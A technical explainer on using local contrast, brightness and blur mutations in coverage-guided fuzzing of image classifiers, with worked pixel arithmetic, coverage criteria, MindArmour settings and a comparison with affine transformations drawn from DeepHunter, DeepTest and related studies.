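# Local contrast, brightness and blur mutations for testing image classifiers, and how far they can go before the label is lost

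## What are local pixel-value mutations, and why test a classifier with them?

A local pixel-value mutation changes the contrast, brightness or sharpness of one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Software testers use these mutations to find mistakes in image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a tester might take a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale digits, each 28 pixels square and pale on a black background, then divide it into a three-by-three grid and darken the upper left ninth. The tip of the top curve fades, but a person still reads a 3. If a network trained on MNIST classifies it as a 7, the tester has found a mistake without asking anyone to label a new picture. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) presents a test generator that uses this grid, with contrast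 change, brightness change and blur as the options for each ninth.

The untouched 3 is the seed image, an image with a known label from which testers make new images. The rule that darkens it is a mutation operator. Operators for contrast, brightness, blur and noise are called pixel-value mutations because they change pixel intensities but keep the picture's geometry. Affine transformations, such as rotation and shearing, move the pixels instead. Testers mutate one region at a time as a precaution. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that mutating the whole image can change so many pixel values that the picture's meaning changes. Mutation strength depends on the operator's setting, the area it covers and the number of times the tester applies it. A mutated image is called error-triggering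 when the network's prediction for it differs from the seed's label, whether or not the classifier is to blame.

### Why labelled images run out

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back part of a labelled collection and count the correct answers. Labelling takes people's time, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 89 papers, identifies the cost of obtaining labels as a basic obstacle to testing deep learning models. Even with more labels, a random sample would resemble the rest of the collection, so images that are rare in the collection would also be rare in the test.

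*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. Suppose one of its units responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network answers "car" whenever both respond strongly. Only something like a photograph of a clown would expose the flaw, and the test set probably has none. The paper also gives a real example, in which a steering network for Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform correctly turned left on one road image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version of it.

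Recent classifiers still have this kind of weakness. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) criticise robustness tests for clustering at two extremes, invisible pixel changes and wholesale changes of dataset. To get pictures that differ visibly from the test set but keep their label, they rewrote captions, generated new images from them and used an object detector to confirm that the labelled object was still there. Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification. Their search favoured edits on which a weaker network did worst, so everyday photographs would cause a smaller drop. Local mutation also produces changes between the two extremes, but it takes less work and is more modest, since it keeps the original photograph and visibly alters a patch of it.

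### A new image without a new label

Every test needs an expected answer, and testers call the source of that answer a test oracle. The oracle problem arises when no practical oracle exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network of roads or cables. Nobody can easily check that the path it returns is the shortest.

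They got around this by running the program again on a related input. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. It must also equal the sum of the distances for the two parts when the tester splits the journey at a point on the route. In their example, a faulty program returned a distance of 34, and reversing and splitting the journey exposed the fault without the tester knowing the true distance.

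A rule of this kind, which says how outputs should relate when inputs change in a known way, is a metamorphic relation. For a classifier *f*, a seed *s* with label *y* and a mutation *m*, it reads:

*if m leaves the meaning of s alone, then f(m(s)) = y.*

The seed's label is the expected answer for the new image. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to image search, where an altered query should still return results from the original query's category.

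The classifier's relation applies only if the mutation preserves the label. Chen and colleagues point out that the reversal test does not work when links run in one direction only, and a mutation that erases the digit breaks the classifier's relation in much the same way. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) treats telling a genuine fault from a relation that did not apply to the input as a separate problem. It adds that a program that never violates a relation may still have faults.

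*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 violations found in tests on text, in which researchers judged 62% to be real faults. Bad input transformations were the most common source of false alarms. The rate may differ for images, but a mutation can also make an image lose its meaning.

### One turn of the fuzzing loop

Testers do not darken digits by hand. They use coverage-guided fuzzing, a method from ordinary software testing in which a program mutates inputs over and over and keeps those that make the system under test do something new. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted it to neural networks. Their tool mutates whole images, and Demir and colleagues later narrowed the mutations to regions, but the loop is much the same. For the handwritten 3 it goes like this:

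1. The fuzzer chooses a seed. Xie and colleagues start only from images that the network already classifies correctly, 1,000 of them for MNIST, so a later mistake must come from the mutation. Seeds that the fuzzer has seldom used have a better chance of selection.
2. It mutates the seed, here by darkening the upper left ninth.
3. It checks a semantic constraint, an automatic test that stands in for a person's judgement, such as a limit on how far pixels may change. If the image fails, the fuzzer throws it away and tries another mutation, up to a fixed number of attempts.
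4. It runs the network. If the answer is anything but 3, the fuzzer files the picture as an error-triggering image and does not mutate it further.
5. If the answer is still 3, the fuzzer looks at the network's internal activity. An image that adds something new joins the pool, where it can become the start of another round. The fuzzer discards the others.

DeepHunter makes the last decision for a whole batch of images at once, because networks process batches quickly. Surviving images return to the pool and can be mutated again, so several mild mutations can add up to a severe one.

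### What the fuzzer counts as new

A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for each image. A coverage criterion uses those numbers to score how much of the network's internal activity a set of test images has exercised. Guo and colleagues describe a working assumption that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find errors, but they also list the link between coverage and finding errors among the field's open problems.

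Pei and colleagues introduced the oldest criterion, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) defines three finer criteria. They are based on the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training images.

K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and measures the share of all sections that at least one test image has reached. With *k* at 1,000, a network of 148 neurons has 148,000 sections.

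Each neuron has two targets, an output below its training minimum and an output above its training maximum. Neuron boundary coverage is the number of these targets that the tests reach, divided by twice the number of neurons.

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper targets, so it is the share of neurons that at least one test image has pushed above their training maximum.

Some coverage criteria are much harder to satisfy than others. Ma and colleagues found that MNIST's own 10,000 test images reached 70.4% of the sections in LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, with *k* at 1,000, but only 9.1% of the boundary targets. Ordinary test images therefore mostly keep a network within the range that training covered, and fuzzing is meant to push it outside. In the DeepHunter experiments, 24 hours of fuzzing raised neuron boundary coverage from 0.4% to 10.8%, averaged over seven networks,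 and plain neuron coverage from 28.3% to 33.9%. However, a meaningless picture might also push neurons outside their training range and raise the score.

### A valid image can have the wrong label

One problem with mutating an image is that it may stop being a sensible input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, but the classifier will name an animal anyway, whereas a well-written square-root function raises an error for a negative number.

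Mutating a valid image can make it invalid. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that added artificial snow to South Korean photographs of power-grid equipment to test how well its fault detector would work in Canada. The snow whited out one image so much that even an expert could not have spotted a fault in it.

A mutation can also fail by producing a valid image that people would no longer give the seed's label. Riccio and Tonella ran several test generators on house numbers showing a 5. One generator, Sinvad, alters a compressed code for the picture instead of its pixels, and it produced an image that people read as a 1. A network that answers "1" for that image is right, but the tool records an error. Where the study's two assessors agreed, they judged 90% of Sinvad's house-number images valid, yet only 9% of the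 valid ones had kept their label.

A local brightness change could do the same damage, although Sinvad does not use such changes. Darkening the left side of a handwritten 8 far enough makes its two left-hand curves disappear into the black background, leaving a passable 3. Blurring the whole digit into a grey smudge instead makes it unrecognizable as any digit. Other cases fall in between, which is why *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of images on which assessors were unsure separately from the share that kept their label.

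### How this differs from an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack also alters an image to change a classifier's answer, typically too slightly for people to notice. *NPC* (2022) describes attacks as ad hoc because they use the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to each pixel, to craft specific examples, and tend to produce similar ones from the same seed image. Testing instead aims to exercise more of the network's decision logic, in the hope of finding errors with different causes.

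Testers and attackers measure success differently. Demir and colleagues set out to raise coverage, and only about 17% of the images they generated for LeNet-1 under k-multisection coverage changed the network's answer. Under neuron boundary coverage, about 6% did. Those rates would be poor for an attack, but the images that the network classified correctly are still useful to a tester because they exercised behaviour that the old test set missed.

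In practice the distinction is less clear. Demir and colleagues call their error-triggering images "adversarial", and Riccio and Tonella think tools that perturb raw pixels belong more to security testing than to functional testing, because similar corruptions are rare in real use unless the camera malfunctions. This seems fair for scattered pixel noise, but less clearly so for a dimmed patch, which a shadow or a dirty lens could produce, although shadows are not usually squares covering a ninth of the image.

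### Too weak or too strong

Mutation strength is therefore hard to choose. Xie and colleagues point out that a very small change leaves the image meaningful but rarely produces a failure, while a very large one produces more failures, but those failures are more likely to be meaningless.

In their tests on ResNet-20, a classifier of small colour photographs, the fuzzer found no error-triggering images when guided by neuron coverage, but 6,100 to 7,900 with each of the other five criteria. Neuron coverage stopped rising early, so the fuzzer added no new images to its pool. Every attempt after that applied just one small mutation to an image already there, which was hardly ever enough to change the classifier's answer.

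With strong mutations, the fuzzer finds many errors, but Ghobari and colleagues warn of spurious ones that would never occur in use. They also warn of false confidence, because testing images the system will never receive leaves less time for those it will, and real flaws can be missed.

A tester can't tell from the number of errors whether a mutation has gone too far. If the tester darkens the 3 in an image until it disappears, every classifier will start to fail, so the error count rises even though the test no longer means anything. A tester who sets the strength by counting errors will keep increasing it, so the limit has to come from something else. Xie and colleagues set it with an arithmetic rule on pixel changes, and both Demir and colleagues and Li and colleagues adopted that rule for their local mutations.

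## How do contrast, brightness and blur work inside one region?

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a local mutation is arithmetic on part of that grid. Let *x* be the seed image and *t* an operator that would change all of it, such as "add 30 to every pixel". To confine *t* to one region, the tester makes a mask *M*, a grid of the same size with a 1 for every pixel inside the region and a 0 for every pixel outside. The mutated image is

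*x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·t(x)*

where the dots mean pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Inside the region the first term vanishes and the pixel takes its value from *t(x)*. Outside it the second term vanishes and the original pixel stays. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, and the same mask serves for each.

Demir and colleagues let the number of regions range from one per pixel to one for the whole image, but they prefer something in between for practical reasons. Their three-by-three grid divides an MNIST image into regions about nine pixels wide.

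### Brightness and contrast

The operator changes brightness by adding a constant to each pixel, *t(x) = x + b*, and contrast by multiplying each pixel by a constant, *t(x) = c·x*. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives both formulas and points out that multiplication enlarges the differences between pixels, whereas addition shifts all pixels equally. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing self-driving networks, used the same arithmetic.

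Multiplying by more than 1 also makes the region brighter overall. A common variant avoids this by scaling around the mean pixel value *μ*:

*t(x) = μ + c·(x − μ)*

Scaling around the mean with *c* above 1 makes pixels lighter than the mean lighter and darker ones darker, and leaves the mean unchanged. At *c* = 0 it gives a flat grey image, while plain multiplication gives a black one. The contrast operator in MindSpore, Huawei's deep-learning framework, returns solid grey at 0 and the original image at 1, which matches scaling around the mean.

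The terms "brightness" and "contrast" mean different things in different tools. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes a test generator in which a brightness parameter of 0 returns a black image and a contrast parameter of 0 returns a grey one. Since its brightness operator turns every image black at 0, it must multiply pixel values, which is what Wang and colleagues call contrast. If a tester uses the setting "brightness 1.5" in a tool that adds instead, each pixel will rise by one or two grey levels out of 255, a change too small to see.

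### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a summary of the pixels around it. A box blur takes the plain mean of a small square centred on the pixel. For a square of three by three, the new value at row *i* and column *j* is

*t(x)ᵢⱼ = (1/9) · (sum of the nine values from rows i − 1 to i + 1 and columns j − 1 to j + 1)*

A Gaussian blur also takes a mean, but it weights a neighbour *u* rows and *v* columns away in proportion to exp(−(*u*² + *v*²)/(2*σ*²)). Nearer pixels count for more, and a larger *σ* makes the weight fall more slowly with distance. A median blur sorts the values in the square and takes the middle one.

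Once *μ* is fixed, brightness and contrast work on each pixel separately. Blur does not, so some researchers classify it differently. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) lists contrast and brightness as pixel-level changes but groups blur with artistic restyling as a texture-level change. Texture-level changes can reveal a network that relies too much on texture. Xie and colleagues, however, count blur as a pixel-value mutation because it moves no pixels.

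### One patch, four mutations

A three-by-three patch of pixels in which every row is 40, 40, 200 shows a vertical edge between a dark area and a light one. In this example, the picture continues with 40s to the left and 200s to the right, and the whole neighbourhood lies inside the region.

| Operator | Each row becomes | Largest change to a pixel | Jump from middle to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 40, 200 | 0 | 160 |
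| Brightness +30 | 70, 70, 230 | 30 | 160 |
| Contrast ×1.5 | 60, 60, 255 | 55 | 195 |
| Contrast ×1.5 around the patch mean | 13, 13, 253 | 53 | 240 |
| Box blur, 3 × 3 | 40, 93, 147 | 53 | 53 |

Multiplying 200 by 1.5 gives 300, which is above the maximum, so the pixel is set to 255. For the blur, the square around the centre pixel holds six 40s and three 200s. They add up to 840, so their average is about 93.

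Plain contrast and blur have almost the same largest pixel change, 55 and 53, but contrast sharpens the edge, while blur turns it into a ramp. The ramp climbs from 40 to 200 in three steps of about 53, so a person sees a soft transition instead of a line. Brightness doesn't change the edge's strength. If the edge helps make a digit a 3, losing it matters more than any single pixel's change, and a rule based only on the largest change doesn't distinguish sharpening the edge from losing it.

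The result also depends on the type of blur. A common three-by-three Gaussian, with weights in the ratio 1, 2, 1 across and down, changes the centre pixel to 80 instead of 93. A median blur leaves it at 40, because that is the middle value of six 40s and three 200s. In the right-hand column the 200s are in the majority and stay at 200, so the edge does not change. The same median blur would remove a single bright speck.

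Blur in a region also depends on which pixels count as neighbours at its rim. In the mask formula, *t* blurs the whole image first, so pixels just inside the region mix with pixels just outside. A tester might instead cut the region out, blur it and paste it back. Pixels at the rim then have no neighbours on one side, so the software has to fill them in. The average blur in imgaug, an image-alteration library, does this by mirroring the pixels next to the rim. If a tester cut out the three-by-three patch and blurred it this way, the 200s in the right-hand column would have mirrored 40s on their right. They would drop by 107 to 93, and each row would read 40, 93, 93. After the patch was pasted back, the edge in the picture would be one pixel further right.

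### Clipping, and why order matters

OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, brings every result *r* back into range with min(max(round(*r*), 0), 255). Anything below 0 becomes black and anything above 255 becomes white. A program that skipped this step and stored only the lowest eight bits would turn 300 into 44, making a highlight nearly black.

According to its documentation page, the library's function *cv.convertScaleAbs* multiplies, adds, takes the absolute value and only then clips, so negative results become positive instead of being clipped to 0. If a tester uses it to subtract 60, a pixel of 40 goes to −20 and comes out as 20, while a darker pixel of 10 goes to −50 and comes out as 50, which makes it the lighter of the two. An early version of the contrast operator that Huawei wrote for MindArmour, MindSpore's security-testing toolkit, calls this function, so strong darkening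 with it can partly invert the shadows.

Clipping permanently loses information. If a tester multiplies the patch by 1.5 and then divides by 1.5, pixels at 40 return to 40, but pixels at 200 are clipped to 255 and return as 170. A later mutation cannot restore what an earlier one clipped, which is one reason the order of operators matters.

The order of brightness and contrast also matters without clipping. Brightness followed by contrast gives 1.5·(*x* + 30) = 1.5*x* + 45, which takes the dark pixels in the patch to 105, whereas contrast followed by brightness gives 1.5*x* + 30, which takes them to 90. Contrast and a box or Gaussian blur would give the same result in either order if pixel values were not capped at 255. With the cap, applying contrast first leaves the centre pixel at (60 + 60 + 255)/3 = 125, and applying blur first leaves it at 93.3 × 1.5 = 140.

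This matters in fuzzing because, as Li and colleagues note, local mutations generally build up variety through repeated application. Additions and multiplications accumulate at different rates. Three rounds of +30 add 90 to a pixel, while three rounds of ×1.5 multiply it by 3.375, which turns everything above 75 white. Plain brightness or contrast changes in separate regions can be applied in either order, since neither uses the other's pixels. Order can matter with blur because it uses pixels from across the border. If the tester brightens one ninth of the image and then blurs the next, some of the added light spreads into the blurred region, which doesn't happen in the reverse order.

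### The edge around the region

A local mutation can also add an edge that was not in the original image. Suppose the region lies in a flat patch of sky where every pixel has the value 100. Adding 30 raises the inside to 130 while the outside stays at 100, which creates a straight edge of 30 around the region. Multiplying by 1.5 instead creates an edge of 50.

Scaling contrast around the region's own mean creates no edge in a flat patch of sky, because every pixel already equals that mean. But if the operator uses the mean of the whole image, say 120, the sky in the region moves from 100 to 90 and a faint edge of 10 appears. Blur does not change a flat area. In grass or fur, a blurred square stands out because it is smoother than its surroundings, even though no line marks its border.

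The new edge makes an error harder to interpret. Image classifiers typically detect edges in their first layers, so a prediction may change mainly because of the square's outline rather than the lighting inside it. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) makes the broader criticism that mutating by region "deconstructs" the images from Demir and colleagues' tool.

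A mask with soft edges removes most of the outline. The mask formula also works for values of *M* between 0 and 1, and for brightness it simplifies to *x′ = x + M·b*. If *M* falls from 1 to 0 through 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the sky goes from 130 to 100 in five steps of 6, which looks more like a shadow than a pasted square. The fade needs space, however, and in a digit region nine pixels across, fading through four pixels on every side would leave a single pixel at full strength. In a photograph several hundred pixels across, four pixels are hardly noticeable.

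Huawei's early MindArmour code has two operators that vary across the image in this way. GradientLuminance builds a pattern that changes steadily with distance from a chosen point, scales it and, in its "light" mode, adds it to the image. With a white centre, a black rim and a rate of 0.3, it adds about 77 at the chosen point and nothing beyond the rim. GradientBlur applies the mask formula several times, with nested circles as masks. In one mode, the innermost circle stays sharp, the ring around it gets a three-by-three Gaussian blur, the next ring gets a five-by-five one, and so on. Each mask has a hard edge, but the blur changes so little from ring to ring that the borders are hard to see.

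### Black backgrounds and photographs

In an MNIST digit, most pixels are exactly 0 and the middle of each stroke is close to 255. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255, so brightening and darkening a region by the same amount have very different effects. If a tester subtracts 30 from a region, the background stays at 0 and only the stroke fades. If the tester adds 30, the white parts of the stroke barely change, but the background rises from 0 to 30 and a dark grey square appears behind the digit.

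Plain contrast never produces such a square, because black pixels have a value of 0 and stay at 0 when multiplied. Multiplying by 0.5 dims the stroke. Multiplying by 1.5 leaves the stroke's white middle unchanged but brightens the grey pixels along its sides, so the line looks thicker. Scaling around the mean can make the square reappear. If the region's mean is 50 and *c* is 0.5, the black background rises to 25. Blur spreads the stroke into the background, which makes it wider and paler and can close a small gap, such as the one that separates a 3 from an 8.

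Some regions of a digit image contain no ink. Multiplying the pixel values to change contrast has no effect there, nor does darkening, and blur has an effect only if a stroke runs just outside the region. Without a nearby stroke, brightening is the only common operator that makes a new image, and the others give the fuzzer a copy of the seed.

Most pixels in an ordinary photograph have values well between 0 and 255, so adding or subtracting 30 shifts nearly all of them and clips few. Multiplying by 1.5 lightens the whole region and turns everything above 170 white, which can erase the detail in clouds or a white shirt. It can also change colours. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 60 becomes 255, 180 and 90, which is closer to yellow because only the red value is clipped. Blur can remove more detail from a photograph than from a digit, since fur, grass and fabric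 consist of small differences between neighbouring pixels.

The parameter for each mutation fixes the arithmetic exactly, but a value that is reasonable for one image may have no effect on a second and make a third invalid. This limits Wang and colleagues' claim that testers can keep images valid by choosing reasonable values. Demir and colleagues' tool applies each chosen mutation to the same region of every image in a batch, so a single setting can dim a stroke in one digit and miss the ink in another.

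### The settings in MindArmour

An older MindArmour fuzzing module by MindSpore had four pixel-value operators, called Contrast, Brightness, Blur and Noise. The newer set has more of them but no separate brightness operator. Its Contrast computes *alpha·x + beta*, so a tester who wants a pure brightness change sets *alpha* to 1 and uses *beta*. The reference page MindSpore's *mindarmour.natural_robustness.transform.image* suggests these ranges:

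| Operator | Main setting | Suggested range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | alpha, the multiplier | 0.2 to 2 | 1 |
| Contrast | beta, the added constant | none given | 0 |
| GaussianBlur | kernel size | none given, except that it cannot be negative | 2 |
| MotionBlur | degree of blur | 1 to 15 | 5 |
| GradientBlur | number of blur kernels | 1 to 8 | 3 |
| GradientLuminance | brightness rate | 0.1 to 0.7 (light), 0.1 to 0.9 (dark) | 0.3 |
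| GaussianNoise, UniformNoise | noise density | 0.001 to 0.15 | 0.1 |

All the operators except the two gradient ones act on the whole image, so a tester has to add a mask to make a mutation local.

The suggested ranges are wide. An *alpha* of 2 turns every pixel above 127 white, and an *alpha* of 0.2 darkens the lightest possible pixel to 51. *Beta*, which controls plain brightness, and the kernel size, which controls plain Gaussian blur, have no suggested maximum.

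MindSpore's *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing*, a worked example on MNIST, uses milder contrast settings, with *alpha* at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 and *beta* at −10, 0 or 10. Even a *beta* of −10, which is meant to darken the digit, could lighten its background, because with *alpha* at 1 the absolute-value step in Huawei's early code would turn a black pixel into a 10. But the example's density settings for Gaussian noise are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the last two exceed the reference page's maximum of 0.15.

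The fuzzer in this example started from 100 digits and produced images that the network classified with 44.5% accuracy. K-multisection coverage rose from 31.5% to 43.8%. The run also used rotation, heavy noise and adversarial attacks, so we can't infer much from the low accuracy about the effect of contrast or blur.

With the *auto_param* option, testers can also let MindArmour draw settings at random from the recommended range. According to the reference page, the selected values "will preserve semantics of image". Xie and colleagues state only as an assumption that one mutation with proper parameters keeps the meaning. The operator has no information about what the image shows, so it will apply the same multiplier to a bold digit and to one so faint that halving its brightness makes it unreadable.

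## Why use these changes rather than rotation or shearing?

DeepHunter rotates, shears, scales and shifts images as well as changing their brightness. Li and colleagues dropped those four affine transformations and kept contrast, brightness and blur. Several reasons could justify that choice, but most rest on argument rather than measurement, and some apply only to large rotations.

### How a matrix moves pixels

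Let *u* and *v* be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the centre of the image. An affine transformation multiplies (*u*, *v*) by a two-by-two matrix and then adds a shift. For rotation by an angle *θ*, the matrix has the rows (cos *θ*, −sin *θ*) and (sin *θ*, cos *θ*), so

*u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ*

*v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ*

A horizontal shear with factor *s* has a matrix with rows (1, *s*) and (0, 1), so *u′ = u + s·v* and *v′ = v*. Each horizontal line of pixels moves sideways in proportion to its distance from the middle line, so an upright stroke leans. A shear of 0.3 moves a pixel from (0, 10) to (3, 10), and a rotation of 30 degrees moves one from (10, 0) to about (8.7, 5).

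After a rotation, most pixels land between grid points, so the software must calculate new values. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) use bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted mean of the four nearest pixels and slightly softens the picture. Rotation also moves the corners of the picture out of the frame and leaves gaps, which the researchers fill with black.

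### Unrecognisable at what angle?

Li and colleagues justify their choice by saying that affine operations "may render images unrecognizable". They take this as a premise and don't specify the angle at which it happens. Without an angle, the claim is true of almost any operator, since enough darkening also makes an image unrecognisable.

Some testers use extreme settings. DeepTest limited rotation to 30 degrees, but it sheared images by a factor of up to 1, which tilts an upright line by 45 degrees, and enlarged them by a factor of up to 6. If the frame stays the same size, a sixfold enlargement leaves one thirty-sixth of the scene in view. However, a tester can avoid such images by lowering the maximum setting and still use the operator.

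Engstrom and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that a small rotation or shift usually looks much the same to a person. They did not test this on people either, but one of their experiments supports it indirectly. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST images with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, then tried 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees on each test digit. The network was right at every angle for 98.2% of the digits. Training could not have produced that result if rotation had destroyed what distinguishes one digit from another. This is weaker evidence than a human test, because a network may use features that people overlook, but it makes it hard to believe that a 30-degree turn leaves digits unreadable.

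Shearing is probably even less of a problem for digits. People's handwriting already leans by different amounts, so a mildly sheared 3 looks like a 3 written by someone else. Differences in handwriting don't produce a grey square behind part of the digit.

### Why DeepHunter allows one affine step

Xie and colleagues keep affine operators but allow only one affine step per image, because they expect several to produce more meaningless images. Their fuzzer records when an image has had its affine step, and from then on applies only pixel-value mutations to that image and all its descendants.

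Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) follow much the same rule in *DeepEvolution*, for the same reason. Their test generator applies a series of pixel-value changes, then makes separate copies of the result, each with a single affine change. They set the permitted range of every operator by hand. Both teams expect that repeated affine changes can spoil images, but neither reports how many images a second change would spoil.

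Rotation and brightening both add up when repeated. For example, four rotations of 20 degrees in the same direction turn an image by 80 degrees.

Affine steps are easy to track. Any sequence of them equals a single affine transformation, whose matrix is the product of the separate matrices (with the shifts carried along). A fuzzer could store that product and reject a mutation when the total angle passes a limit. It could also apply the combined transformation once to the seed, which would avoid the extra softening from repeated interpolation. The one-step rule is simpler to program, but it forbids harmless pairs, such as a turn of five degrees followed by a shift of one pixel.

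### When pixels no longer line up

Rotation and shearing move pixels, which causes a problem for any automatic check that compares two images position by position. If a row of pixels has the values 40, 40, 200, followed by more 200s, moving the whole picture one pixel to the left changes those three values to 40, 200, 200. The middle pixel changes by 160, although hardly anyone would notice the move. Brightening the row by 30 is easier to see, but it changes each pixel by only 30.

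It follows from the arithmetic that a check that limits pixel changes, as DeepHunter's does, can reject an invisible shift and accept a visible brightening. Engstrom and colleagues make the same point about small rotations, which can leave an image looking similar to a person while changing its pixel values a lot.

After a rotation, an image's pixels no longer line up with those of the seed. Xie and colleagues handle this by changing the reference image, against which the fuzzer measures later mutations. The reference is the seed until an affine step such as rotation is applied. After a rotation, the reference is a rotated image, so the pixels line up again. This works only if the rotation kept the seed's meaning, which they assume for their chosen settings.

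The description of the new reference image is inconsistent. The formal definition uses the image just after the rotation, including any earlier brightening, which would let the fuzzer change pixels by the full limit again. The pseudocode uses the original seed with the same rotation, so earlier brightening still counts against the limit. That is safer in this respect, but the pseudocode compares the newly rotated image with the old reference before replacing it, and the reset is supposed to prevent that mismatch.

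Ben Braiek and Khomh instead use the structural similarity index, which scores two images on luminance, contrast and structure, and they reject images that score below a threshold. But the index still compares matching positions, so a rotation lowers the score even when the picture's meaning is unchanged.

Another solution is to reverse the movement. If the fuzzer rotated the image by 12 degrees, it can rotate a copy back by 12 degrees and compare that copy with the seed. Interpolation and lost corners leave some differences, but most pixels line up again.

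### Turning one region by itself

A tool that changes individual regions of an image has another reason to avoid rotation. A rotated region no longer lines up with the rest of the image along its border.

Rotating or shearing one region of an image can break lines that cross its border. If an MNIST image is divided into a three-by-three grid, each region is about nine pixels wide. When a horizontal stroke runs through the middle of one region into the next, rotating the first region by 30 degrees shifts its part of the stroke about 2.7 pixels up or down at the border, which can be enough to separate it from the rest. In a 224-pixel-square photograph divided the same way, a rotation of only 10 degrees would shift a straight line by more than six pixels.

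Changing the brightness of a region can leave a visible outline around it, but every line in the picture still joins up. Rotating or shearing the region can break the lines that cross its edge. Softening the mask helps with brightness changes but not much with these breaks, because it blends two misaligned copies of a line and makes it appear double.

This argument comes from geometry rather than experiment, but it is a better argument for regional tools than the one Li and colleagues give. It doesn't apply to rotating the whole image, which tears nothing, and a tester could also avoid tearing by bending a region smoothly so that the movement fades to zero at the border. Engstrom and colleagues mention an attack by Xiao and others that moves individual pixels under a smoothness requirement. Such a bend is not an affine transformation, though, and takes more work to specify than an angle.

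### Labels that depend on which way is up

Rotation can change an image's label while leaving the image valid. A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and some text reads as a different string after a half turn. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on such strings.

A half turn can make a 6 look like a 9. This is a sound argument against half turns, but a weak one against 30-degree rotations, which only tilt the 6. Even a half turn can be useful if the tester changes the expected answer to 9.

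Changing an image's orientation is a bigger problem when the network's output is a direction. Tian and colleagues tested networks that steer cars, and they point out that a 30-degree rotation may change the correct steering angle, which is hard to define automatically. This affected how they counted errors.

### What DeepTest found

Tian and colleagues tested three networks, Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, which predict a steering angle from road images and had placed well in Udacity's self-driving competition. They applied seven operators, each with ten settings, to 1,000 seed images to produce 70,000 new ones, and measured how much each operator raised neuron coverage above that of the seed images.

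DeepTest first discarded any setting that changed the network's average squared error by more than 0.03, because it might have changed the correct steering angle. It then compared each remaining prediction with the human driver's angle, and counted it as wrong if its squared error exceeded five times the network's average squared error on the original images.

| Operator | Median coverage rise, Chauffeur's convolutional part | Median coverage rise, Epoch | Errors in all three networks |
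|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 67% | 269% | 144 |
| Contrast | 80% | 179% | 43 |
| Blur | 28% | 21% | 41 |
| Translation | 99% | 155% | 56 |
| Shearing | 113% | 398% | 23 |
| Rotation | 134% | 193% | 13 |
| Scaling | 0.7% | 93% | 10 |

The pixel-value operators produced 228 of the 330 errors and the affine ones 102, but the filter makes this comparison unreliable. It removes rotations that raise the network's average error, whether they do so by changing the correct angle or because the network handles them badly. The 13 rotation errors may therefore be an undercount. Oddly, rotation raised Chauffeur's coverage twice as much as brightness did, yet produced no counted errors in that network. The strengths are not matched either, since nobody knows what rotation is equivalent to adding 100 to every pixel.

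The researchers also checked the errors by hand and judged 27 of the 330 to be false alarms. The two examples they print are a translated image and a sheared one. This fits the worry about affine operators, but two examples are too few to show which family causes more false alarms.

Even with the filter, the affine operators accounted for almost a third of the errors. All the shearing errors came from Rambo and all the rotation and scaling errors from Epoch, so a tester who left out these operators would have missed weaknesses specific to each of those networks.

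### Errors that a brightness change cannot expose

Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect of rotation on classifiers more directly, using MNIST, CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They limited rotation to 30 degrees either way and shifts to about a tenth of the image's width or height. For each image they tried one random change, then searched a grid of angles and shifts for the worst one.

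| Accuracy of ordinary classifiers | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random rotation | 95.7% | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Worst of 31 rotations | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Worst combination of rotation and shift | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

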